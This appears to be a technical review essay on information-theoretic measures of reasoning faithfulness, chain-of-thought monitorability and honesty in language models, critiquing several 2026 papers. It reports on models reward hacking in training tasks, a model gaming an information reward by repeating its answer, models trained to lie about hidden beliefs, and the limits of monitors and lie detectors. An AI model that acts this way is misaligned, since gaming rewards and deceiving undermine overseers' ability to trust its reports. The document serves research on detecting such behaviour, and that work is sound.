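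To validate the measures, the researchers compared two models on graduate-level science questions, using only cases where a hint in the prompt changed the answer. Four language-model judges decided whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. They found that it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The entropy and both gradient shares also ranked Qwen as more faithful, but KL-Nec ranked DeepSeek higher, by a statistically significant margin.

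This is weak support for the measures that ranked the two models correctly, because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would get a single ranking of two models right half the time. The backward result is also hard to interpret. The paper attributes it to a bias in KL-Nec, but acknowledging a hint is closer to completeness than to necessity. The hint remains available when the reasoning is blocked, so a model that openly follows hints may give the same answer with or without its reasoning.

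### Why KL divergence misleads when answers are nearly certain

Suppose blocking part of the text reverses a model's preferred answer from "yes" to "no".

| Probability of "yes", normally | Probability of "yes", with the text blocked | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.08 nats |
| 99.9% | 1% | 4.6 nats |
| 99.9% | 0.01% | 9.2 nats |

The preferred answer reverses in every row, but the divergence varies more than a hundredfold. When the model is nearly certain, the divergence is roughly log(1/p), where p is the blocked probability of its preferred answer. Lowering p from 1% to 0.01% hardly matters to a user, but it doubles the divergence.

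*Faithfulness as Information Flow* found this problem in a model trained to repair code, whose answers had become nearly deterministic. KL-DE depended strongly on the entropy of the answer, but not in one consistent direction, so the researchers could not read it as a clean measure of shortcuts. The gradient share varied much more smoothly. For a choice between two answers, this is because growing certainty shrinks every token's gradient by the same factor, which cancels when each gradient is divided by the total. The paper does not attribute KL-Nec's backwards ranking of the two models to near-certainty.

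### The square-root bound

Another way to judge written reasoning is to ask how much it helps someone predict what the model will do. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, study monitors, which are models that read another model's reasoning to detect some attribute Y of its output. Y might be whether a piece of code solves the problem or only passes the visible tests. They define the uplift δ as the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning, minus the accuracy of the best one that reads only the prompt. Their theorem is

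0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; R | C)), with information in nats

The proof of the upper limit has four steps.

1. The best monitor always guesses the most probable value of Y, so its accuracy is the highest probability in its distribution.
2. The highest probability with the reasoning can't exceed the highest without it by more than the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, that sum is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence.
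4. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, and the average divergence is I(Y; R | C).

If Y is a yes-or-no attribute, a monitor can be right at least half the time without reading the reasoning, so the uplift can't exceed 50 percentage points. The theorem therefore lowers that limit only when the information is below 0.125 nats, which is 18% of the maximum for a yes-or-no attribute. To rule out an uplift of 10 points, the information must be below 0.005 nats.

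The bound can be tightened. Probabilities add up to 1, so if one rises, the others must together fall by the same amount. A single probability can therefore rise by at most half the sum in step 2. Halving the bound in that step gives √(I/2), which is informative when I is below 0.5 nats and rules out a 10-point uplift when I is below 0.02 nats. Fano's inequality gives a slightly tighter bound when "yes" and "no" are equally likely for every prompt.

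| I(Y; R given C) | Largest uplift, as published | With step 2 halved | From Fano's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 nats | 10 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| 0.02 nats | 20 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 0.125 nats | no limit | 25 points | 24 points |
| 0.5 nats | no limit | no limit | 45 points |

The published bound is even weaker for rare attributes, which are often the ones that matter. If 5% of outputs misbehave regardless of the prompt, a monitor that always guesses "no" is right 95% of the time, so the uplift is at most 5 points. The published bound tightens this limit only if the information is below 0.00125 nats.

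Accuracy is also a poor measure of usefulness for rare attributes. Suppose the reasoning looks suspicious in 10% of cases, and the output misbehaves in 40% of those cases and in no others. Guessing "no misbehaviour" is still most accurate in every case, so the reasoning gives zero uplift in accuracy. Yet it carries 0.1 nats of information about the misbehaviour, and a reviewer who checked only the suspicious cases would catch all of it.

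The theorem can only show that monitoring will not help much, and showing this requires an upper bound on I(Y; R | C). It guarantees no minimum accuracy for a monitor, so it cannot provide assurance that one works.

A real monitor will usually fall short of the best possible one. Anwar and colleagues bound that shortfall by √(2e), where e is the sum of two average KL divergences. One measures how badly the monitor predicts the model's outputs from its reasoning, and the other how badly it judges the outputs. This bound is also vacuous for long outputs. If the monitor's prediction error is just 0.01 nats per token, the first divergence is 2 nats for a 200-token output, which alone puts the bound at 200 percentage points.

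### Necessary but not sufficient

Measuring I(Y; R | C) requires labels for the attribute. Anwar and colleagues therefore turn to I(A; R | C), the information that the reasoning carries about the whole output. Because Y depends only on the output and the prompt, the reasoning says nothing more about Y to someone who has both. The chain rule then gives

I(A; R | C) = I(Y; R | C) + I(A; R | Y, C)

Neither term on the right can be negative. A positive uplift requires I(Y; R | C) to be positive, so I(A; R | C) must be positive too. Monitoring can therefore help only if the reasoning and the output share information.

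It is not sufficient, because the last term may hold all of the information. Suppose half of a model's summaries of a contract use bullet points and, independently, half contain an invented clause. If the reasoning covers only the choice of format, it carries 1 bit of information about the output but none about the invented clause.

The equation covers only attributes of the output, so it does not apply to a monitor that looks for a property of the model itself, such as whether the model knows it is being tested. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

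### Training on an estimate of the information

Anwar and colleagues also used an estimate of I(A; R | C) as a training reward. The model writes 16 chains of reasoning for the same prompt, each followed by an answer a. For chain r, the estimate is

ln p(a | r, C) − ln [average of p(a | r′, C) over all 16 chains r′]

If an answer has a probability of 80% after its own chain and 5% after each of the other 15, the estimate is 2.1 nats. If all 16 chains give it 80%, the estimate is zero. The reward is therefore zero for a model that always reasons its way to the same correct answer, even if its reasoning is faithful.

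On average, the estimate can't exceed I(A; R | C) or, for InfoNCE with 16 candidates, ln 16 nats. I(A; R | C) is an upper bound on I(Y; R | C), which limits how large the uplift can be. Raising the estimate therefore guarantees nothing about the uplift. Anwar and colleagues prove the weaker result that if training only adds content to the reasoning and raises I(A; R | C), no attribute becomes harder to predict and at least one becomes easier, though not necessarily the one the monitor looks for.

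The reward also divides each estimate by the length of the output, which takes it still further from the theorem. Before this division, the expected estimate for any 16 chains is the information that an answer carries about which chain produced it, so it can't be negative. Yet the reported averages were as low as −0.160 in the mathematics task described below. Either the division by length caused this, or the probabilities in the formula were not those from which the model sampled. These numbers can't be used in the square-root bound.

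The researchers trained the model on three tasks in which it could earn the reward without solving the problem. They call this hacking. They also rewarded the model when a monitor judged its reasoning to be honest work. The table compares results without and with the added information reward, averaged over the last 100 training steps.

| Task | Solved | Hacked | Monitor's accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing "no hack", with the reward |
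|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python programming | 25% → 71% | 72% → 12% | 28% → 89% | 88% |
| Hard mathematics | 1% → 19% | 97% → 1% | 6% → 94% | 99% |
| Formalising theorems | 1% → 23% | 98% → 26% | 1% → 51% | 74% |

The reward clearly reduced hacking, but it is much less clear that it made the reasoning more informative to the monitor. After training with the reward, hacks were so rare in the mathematics and theorem tasks that always guessing "no hack" would have beaten the monitor. In the programming task, the monitor was less than one point better than that guess. The theorem concerns uplift, and these monitors had almost none over always guessing "no hack", though a better monitor might have had more.

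Other evidence suggests that the reasoning did improve. A language-model judge scored, from 0 to 4, how completely the reasoning covered the steps to the answer. The information reward raised this score from 1.7 to 2.6 in programming and from 1.0 to 2.5 for theorems, but barely changed it in mathematics, where it was already 3.3.

Copying the output into the reasoning would also raise the estimate. More than half of the chains for the theorem task contained the complete output, but none did when the researchers rewarded only genuine solutions. They consider the copying a form of drafting because the model sometimes revised what it had written. Deleting all copied text changed the monitor's accuracy by at most 1.5 points in any task, so copying did not produce the gains.

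In a separate test, a 120-billion-parameter model was told that the reward favoured reasoning from which its answer could be predicted. It then stated its answer at least twice in 55% of chains, compared with 4% under the normal prompt, and the estimate rose by 26%. The judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases, but repeating the answer can evidently raise the estimate without giving a reader any new information.

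The estimate also tracked the monitor's accuracy less closely once it was a training target. Without the information reward, the two fell together during training, with rank correlations of 0.93 in programming and 0.87 in mathematics. With the reward, the correlations were only 0.35 and 0.04. Anwar and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the reward keeps the reasoning informative under pressure from the monitor. The drop also means that a developer who trains on the estimate can no longer use it to check the result.

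### Faithful and efficient information

The measures so far treat the reasoning as one block. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) looks at individual steps. A language model reads a finished solution and draws a graph of which earlier steps each step logically needs. For each step and for the final answer, the paper considers the information shared with all the earlier steps, given the question. The chain rule splits this into the information the needed steps provide and what the other earlier steps add beyond that.

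The paper calls the information from needed steps faithful and the rest unfaithful. It also separates efficient steps, which lead to the answer, from steps that don't. Suppose the total information is 10 bits, divided as follows.

| | Steps that lead to the answer | Steps that lead nowhere |
|---|---|---|
| From the steps it needs | 6 bits | 1 bit |
| From other earlier steps | 2 bits | 1 bit |

Unfaithfulness is then 30% and inefficiency is 20%. The length of a solution does not determine whether it is faithful, since the model may really follow a long detour.

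The split is exact if the graph is fixed before the model writes anything. Here the graph comes from the finished text and differs between responses, so it depends on the steps whose information it is supposed to divide.

The measurements are further away from mutual information. Liu and colleagues generated each response at temperature 0, so the model always chose the most probable token. The question then determines the whole response, so given the question, no step has any uncertainty and the mutual information between steps is zero. They instead calculated how much the model's next-token probabilities change when they delete earlier steps from its context. That is a reasonable test of dependence, and it has the advantage of being an intervention, but the information identity doesn't describe it.

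The decomposition also leaves out the shortcut that completeness is meant to detect. Everything in it is conditional on the question, so information that passes directly from the prompt to the answer does not appear in any cell. If a model took its answer from a hint and ignored all its reasoning, both parts of the answer's score would be zero, and the share would be undefined.

In practice, the scores responded to hints. The researchers gave a 30-billion-parameter model its own earlier answer, said that an expert endorsed it, and told the model not to mention this. The unfaithful share of the answer's dependence rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set. This share can rise simply because the answer depends less on the steps it needs. The increases are also small for an intervention designed to produce unfaithful reasoning.

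Unfaithful answers also tended to be uncertain, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. Liu and colleagues treat this as a finding about reasoning, but some of the correlation may come from the measure itself, because the score is computed from KL divergences, whose size depends on how certain the model is.

The part about efficiency has better support. Asking the model to avoid irrelevant steps cut its inefficiency on the first set of problems from 36% to 18%. When the researchers deleted all the steps that didn't lead to the answer and regenerated the answers, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset.

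The same contrast appeared in training. A 4-billion-parameter model's inefficiency was 17% after ordinary fine-tuning and 10% after fine-tuning on solutions without the useless steps. Its unfaithfulness was 19.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 19.7% after fine-tuning for faithfulness, with a standard error of about 0.6 points. Before any fine-tuning, its unfaithfulness was 17.3%.

### Closing the direct route from prompt to answer

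*CASE* tries to make the answer depend on the reasoning through both training and a change to the model's attention. The training set contains questions with reasoning and answers written by a stronger model, plus three altered versions:

- the same question with reasoning that leads to a different answer
- the same reasoning and answer with a misleading cue added to the question
- the same reasoning and answer with the question removed

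On the altered versions, the model learns only to predict the answer. The paper links each loss to mutual information. For the version without a question, the relevant inequality is

I(R; A) ≥ H(A) − (average loss on the answer)

Lowering the loss raises this lower bound, but the inequality concerns the reasoning and answers in the training set, which another model wrote and which do not change. If there are four equally likely answers and the reasoning always states the right one, the information is 2 bits throughout training. If training cuts the average loss from 1.5 to 0.2 bits, the lower bound rises from 0.5 to 1.8 bits because the model has become better at predicting the answer from that reasoning. Neither this inequality nor the bound on I(R; A | C) that goes with the altered reasoning covers reasoning that the model writes itself.

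*CASE* proves an upper bound on I(C; A | R), which measures how far the reasoning is from complete. The bound is the average divergence between the answer distributions that two different prompts produce with the same reasoning. The researchers can't calculate it because they don't know the true distributions, so they instead train the model to give the same answer with and without one misleading cue per question. This training objective is sensible, but it is no longer an upper bound.

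When the trained model answers, a mask prevents the answer tokens from attending to the question. The paper proves that the question can then affect the answer only through the activations at the reasoning's positions. As with KL-DE, those activations may carry more information than the words do, as the paper states explicitly. The theorem therefore doesn't establish faithfulness as the paper defines it, because that definition refers to the written text.

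*CASE* scored highest on a combined measure of faithfulness in all 12 model-dataset pairs, beating the best alternative by an average of 37% with about the same accuracy. Most of that improvement came from the mask, as these combined scores for Llama-3.1-8B show.

| Version | Easy science questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.165 | 0.297 |
| Training only | 0.217 | 0.320 |
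| Mask only | 0.627 | 0.630 |
| Both | 0.646 | 0.650 |

The losses derived from information theory therefore contributed little by themselves. The mask also has a built-in advantage on some tests. If it hides the question while the model answers, and testers replace the reasoning with dots, the model has little information to answer from, so its answer will often change. On true-or-false questions, the mask has to leave the statement visible, and the direct effect of the question on Llama's answers was larger with *CASE* (0.48) than without it (0.38).

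*Faithfulness as Information Flow* changes only how training updates the weights, not the finished model's attention. In its most successful method, only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the update. The researchers trained a small model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. After ordinary training, the model often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them. With the modified updates, it mentioned the hint much more often and correctly solved more of the problems with wrong hints.

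They then tested the route by changing the number in the hint, either in the prompt or where the reasoning repeated it, and comparing how far each change moved the answer's probabilities. With ordinary training, the prompt increasingly dominated the answer. With the modified updates, the copy in the reasoning mattered about as much as the prompt or more. The comparison still uses KL divergence, but it divides the difference between the two effects by their sum, which removes much of the dependence on scale.

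A larger model trained on mathematics without hints later received wrong ones. It followed them about as often after the modified training as after ordinary training. After the modified training, its reasoning contained the hint in about 90% of the cases where it followed one, whereas under ordinary training that share fell as training went on.

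## Honesty, and why mutual information does not separate lying from truth-telling

Suppose a speaker believes "yes" on half of a set of questions and "no" on the other half, and always says the opposite of what they believe. A listener who knows this can recover each belief by reversing the statement. The statement A therefore carries the full 1 bit of information about the belief B, just as it would if the speaker were honest.

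Mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling π of the statements:

I(B; π(A)) = I(B; A)

Relabelling the answers doesn't change the mutual information. By the data-processing inequality, a processing step can't raise it, and both relabelling and undoing the relabelling are processing steps. With four possible answers, there are 24 ways to pair beliefs with answers. Only one of these is honest, but all 24 carry 2 bits.

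Mutual information can still rule honesty out. An honest speaker's statements determine the speaker's beliefs, so I(B; A) equals H(B), and any lower value means some statements don't match the beliefs. For evenly split yes-or-no beliefs, 0 bits means the statements are independent of the beliefs. If I(B; A) is at most 0.5 bits for such beliefs, Fano's inequality implies that the speaker contradicts them between 11% and 89% of the time.

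Payments designed to reward honest answers face the same limit. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) studies reports that nobody can check, such as restaurant reviews. It proposes paying each person the mutual information between their report and someone else's. Random or careless reporting can't raise this payment, but someone who always swaps "good" and "bad" receives the same payment as they would for telling the truth.

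They also prove that no truthful payment rule can always pay more for honest reports than for every such relabelling, unless the payer knows something about how opinions are distributed. Suppose 70% of diners like a restaurant and everyone reverses their report. The payer receives the same reports as if 30% liked it and everyone told the truth, so the payments must be the same. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by assuming that fewer than half of the participants adopt any one relabelling. If more than half did, the honest participants would be in the minority.

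### Fixing how the listener reads

The usual repair is to decide in advance how the listener will interpret the statements. Suppose the listener starts with 50% on each belief. On hearing "yes", the listener puts 90% on the speaker believing "yes", and does the same for "no". The score is the average of

log₂ (q(b | a) / p(b))

where p is the listener's starting probability and q the probability after the statement. This is the lower bound on mutual information from the start of the report, but with q set by convention instead of fitted to data. A truth-teller gains the listener log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits per statement. The perfect liar costs the listener 2.32 bits, because log₂(0.1/0.5) is −2.32.

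| Share of statements that are lies | Mutual information | Score for a listener who trusts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 0.85 bits |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits | −0.74 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | −2.00 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit | −2.32 bits |

The score is positive only if the speaker lies less than about 27% of the time, a cutoff that depends on how much the listener trusts the speaker. A listener who trusts the speaker at 99% gains 0.99 bits from a truth-teller, but loses on average from anyone who lies more than 15% of the time. For a given level of trust, the score falls linearly as the lie rate rises, so it contains the same information as the lie rate, which is easier to interpret.

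The guarantee now depends on the stated convention that "yes" means the speaker believes "yes". If two people agree to swap "yes" and "no", the perfect liar is honest, and no amount of data on beliefs and statements can show which convention applies. In ordinary English, the convention is rarely in doubt. The practical danger is that an evaluator may train the listener on the liar's own statements and beliefs. The listener will then learn to reverse the statements, and the score will rise to 1 bit.

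Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a listener of this kind to train language models. They score an answer by how much it raises the log-probability that the listener, a separate model, gives to other models' answers. Rewards from a listener with only 135 million parameters, which had not been fine-tuned, restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training.

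The main theorem states that honest answering is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium scores higher. An equilibrium in which the models relabel their answers can score the same, so the untrained listener's ordinary reading of English matters more than the theorem suggests. The score also measures how well an answer predicts other models' answers, so a falsehood that all the models repeat would score well.

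### Deception among senders without a dictionary

Animal signals have no agreed definitions, so theories of animal signalling have to derive a signal's meaning from how senders use it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed an influential definition of deception on this basis in *Signals* (2010). A signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if senders use it systematically and benefit at the receiver's expense.

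Fallis and Lewis (2019), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, object that a signal should not count as misleading just because it makes a false possibility more likely. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find nothing. The probabilities change from a third each to a half, a half and zero. The other empty cup now seems more likely to hold the ball, even though you have learned only something true.

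They propose that a signal is misleading if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall, and deceptive if the sender also benefits in a way that explains why the signal persists. They drop the requirement that the receiver be worse off, since people tell white lies for the listener's good.

Their main example is an imaginary species whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, in equal numbers. A male chooses where to mate after receiving a signal from the female. Terrestrial and amphibious females both do best on the beach, but males do slightly better on land with terrestrial females and in water with amphibious ones. These females can get males to choose the beach by sending a half-truth or by sometimes lying.

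| | Half-truth | Occasional lies |
|---|---|---|
| What the two types signal | Both send "terrestrial or amphibious" | Each sends the other's signal two times in nine |
| Probability of the true type, initially 33% | Rises to 50% | Falls to 22% after a lie |
| Where the male takes them | Beach | Beach |
| Information about the female's type | 0.92 bits | 1.08 bits |

Under Skyrms's definition, the half-truth is deception because it raises the probability of one false type. Fallis and Lewis count only the lies as deception and treat the half-truth as withholding information. The lying females' signals carry more information than the half-truths, so a rise in mutual information doesn't show that deception has fallen. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so it is hard to say that the distinction matters to the male.

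If accuracy means the logarithm of the probability given to the truth, a signal is misleading exactly when its single-case score is negative. Once the receiver's probabilities match the senders' actual habits, the average score is the mutual information, which is never negative, so the signals can't all be misleading. Fallis and Lewis show that the signals in Skyrms's claimed example of universal deception only eliminate false states. This limit doesn't apply when the receiver's trust is fixed, and the perfect liar misleads such a receiver every time.

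A deceptive signal can stop counting as deceptive under Fallis and Lewis's definition once its receivers adapt to it. For example, some female fireflies imitate the mating signal of another species and eat the males that respond. Once the males' probabilities reflect this, the signal raises the chance of a mate and the chance of a predator in the same proportion, and rules out only that nobody is there. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* compares this case with an executive's question, "if everyone knows that we're lying, is a lie really a lie?"

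Fallis and Lewis, in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, later offered a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead. The revision supports the view that a convention is needed, since the probabilities alone wrongly implied that mimicry, a standard example of deception, does not mislead. Martínez's *Deception as Cooperation* raises a different problem with theories like Skyrms's, which classify some fully cooperative signalling as deceptive.

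### What conflicting interests leave room for

Economists have worked out how much a speaker can credibly convey when the listener knows that their interests differ. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the speaker then reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The original proof contained errors, but *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) confirms the theorem and repairs its proof.

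Suppose a contractor knows the right budget for a job, which is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1 million. The client wants to set that budget, while the contractor wants $100,000 more, and each one's loss grows with the square of the gap between the budget set and the one they want. If the client believed exact figures, the contractor would overstate the right budget by $100,000, so the client can't trust such figures.

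The contractor can credibly say only whether the right budget is below or above $300,000. The client then sets the budget at $150,000 or $650,000. For a job that needs exactly $300,000, the contractor wants $400,000, which is midway between those two budgets, and so has no reason to prefer either statement. The same reasoning shows how much the contractor can credibly say under other conflicts of interest.

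| Extra money the contractor wants | Ranges the contractor can report | Information about the right budget |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 7 | 2.55 bits |
| $50,000 | 3 | 1.40 bits |
| $100,000 | 2 | 0.88 bits |
| $250,000 or more | 1 | 0 bits |

These statements are all true, yet they conceal most of what the contractor knows. A naive client who accepted every figure would receive far more information, because adding $100,000 to every figure only relabels them. The limits in the table come from incentives, so they can't be calculated from what the speaker knows. They apply to free, uncheckable talk with a listener who knows what the speaker wants, and an auditor rarely knows that about a language model.

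### Measuring what a model believes

To claim that a language model is honest, we need a measure of what the model believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable, and a truthful answer as a correct one. The paper proves that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable model with enough information. A model that lacks the capability or information can give an honest answer that is wrong, or a dishonest one that happens to be correct.

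The MASK benchmark applies the definition of honesty. Ren and colleagues ask for a model's belief three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. If the answers are inconsistent, they record no belief. A judge model labels the position each reply takes on the proposition, or marks the reply as non-committal. These labels supply the convention of meaning that mutual information lacks, so MASK can directly count disagreements between the model's statements and its beliefs. The automated labels agreed with manual ones in 86.4% of a sample.

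MASK's honesty score is 100% minus the lie rate, so a model that always evades the question scores 100%. Of the ten models listed in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest lie rate, at 27%, but no model was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time. At least 27% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's replies were therefore evasive or concerned questions on which it had no consistent belief. MASK also doesn't count omissions, so a model could score well while telling half-truths.

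MASK takes a model's belief from another of its outputs, given under different conditions. Some evidence suggests that this output is a reasonable stand-in for belief. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that deceptive answers changed more easily than honest ones when researchers reworded the question, sampled again or added noise to the activations. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and used it to predict responses to new prompts. This worked better for more capable models.

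These are useful signs of a stable belief, but a model that gave the same false answer in every setting would also pass a consistency test. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a stricter standard by Herrmann and Levinstein, under which an internal state counts as a belief only if it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model. Testing whether the model uses the state requires an intervention, not just a probe.

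Friedl and colleagues prove a related limit for training. Suppose a model learns to judge whether code is correct, and an engineer's feedback is right on every training example. A model that reports its own judgement and one that predicts the engineer's judgement behave identically in training, so no statistic calculated from their training answers, whether accuracy or an information measure, can distinguish them. They differ only later, on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch.

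The theorem assumes that training does not favor any one of several equally capable models. It shows only that training may produce a dishonest one, and gives no probability for this. It also does not rule out methods that examine the model's internals.

### Separating lies from changes of mind

Recent datasets try to separate honesty from accuracy by comparing a model's answers across prompts. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) asks science and mathematics questions without context, then repeats them with a user who claims expertise and prefers a particular answer. It counts a switch to that answer as a lie. However, a user's claim to hold a doctorate in mathematics is also evidence for the user's answer, so the model may have come to believe it. MASK tries to avoid this problem by excluding prompts that present new evidence.

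*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what it consistently answers as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. It tests whether probes can recover that belief while the model plays a character who contradicts it. The test uses only questions that the model answers correctly by default. This suits the paper's purpose of finding known facts, but it also means that every lie is false, so the test can't distinguish a probe that detects lies from one that detects false statements.

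It is harder to tell whether a model is lying when it plays a character, because it might adopt the character's belief for the length of the conversation. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) finds the same uncertainty in models trained to lie. A model trained to call the sky green may believe it, or may have learned the reply as a reflex. The paper examines seven families of such models and finds little evidence that most of them held the contrary belief.

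They therefore trained 13 models to state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. Some models, for example, believed the user was a woman but told the user they had no information about gender. To check that the belief went beyond the training examples, they set tasks such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The newer version of the gender models acted on the belief in 78% of such cases and the older one in 60%.

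They then compared lie detectors on these models and on models that had only been told to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest statements not flagged, so random guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 85% | 52% | 0.75 |
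| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 0.62 |

The first probe's accuracy was close to chance, but its scores still ranked a lie above an honest statement about three-quarters of the time. Much of its failure therefore came from its cutoff, which had been set on ordinary text and no longer suited these models. A judge that read the written reasoning reached 82%, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning.

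Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the selection is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires a way to detect the lie. Any such test set therefore leaves out lies that nobody can detect, which may be the most important ones. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

### What a data-processing argument adds

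Given a measure of belief, the data-processing inequality can show what a detector or a system cannot do. A model that believes the user is a woman and one that believes the user is a man may each deny that belief in the same words. If the wording doesn't vary with the belief, the denial carries 0 bits about it, and no detector that reads only the denial can recover it. A detector would have to get that information from the model's reasoning, activations or other answers.

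The same argument can prove that a system misreports a belief. Suppose a company's model forms a view on yes-or-no questions, and a second model answers customers using only a script that carries 0.2 bits about that view. The answers then carry at most 0.2 bits about it. If the first model's views are evenly split between yes and no, then by Fano's inequality the system contradicts those views at least 24% of the time.

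A claim of honesty is harder to support. Let A be the model's statement, B its true belief, and B̂ its measured belief. Suppose the measured beliefs are evenly split and agree with the statements 85% of the time. By Fano's inequality, B̂ and A share at least 0.39 bits. If the measurement depends on the statement only through the true belief, A → B → B̂ is a Markov chain, so the mutual information I(B; A) is also at least 0.39 bits.

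A probe on activations just before the model answers may break that chain, because those activations can also encode what the model is about to say. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that the relevant fact remained readable at that point under deceptive instructions, but cautions that the reading is not a direct measure of belief. Asking the model in a separate conversation makes the chain more plausible. Even then, the perfect liar's answers share 1 bit of information with its belief, well above a minimum of 0.39.

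The lie rate is more useful than mutual information, and we can bound it with simple arithmetic. If measurements of a model's beliefs are wrong 10% of the time and disagree with 15% of its statements, the true lie rate is between 5% and 25%. If the measurement errors are independent of the lies, the rate is 6.25%. Both calculations depend on the 10% error rate, which researchers can't establish without models whose beliefs they already know.
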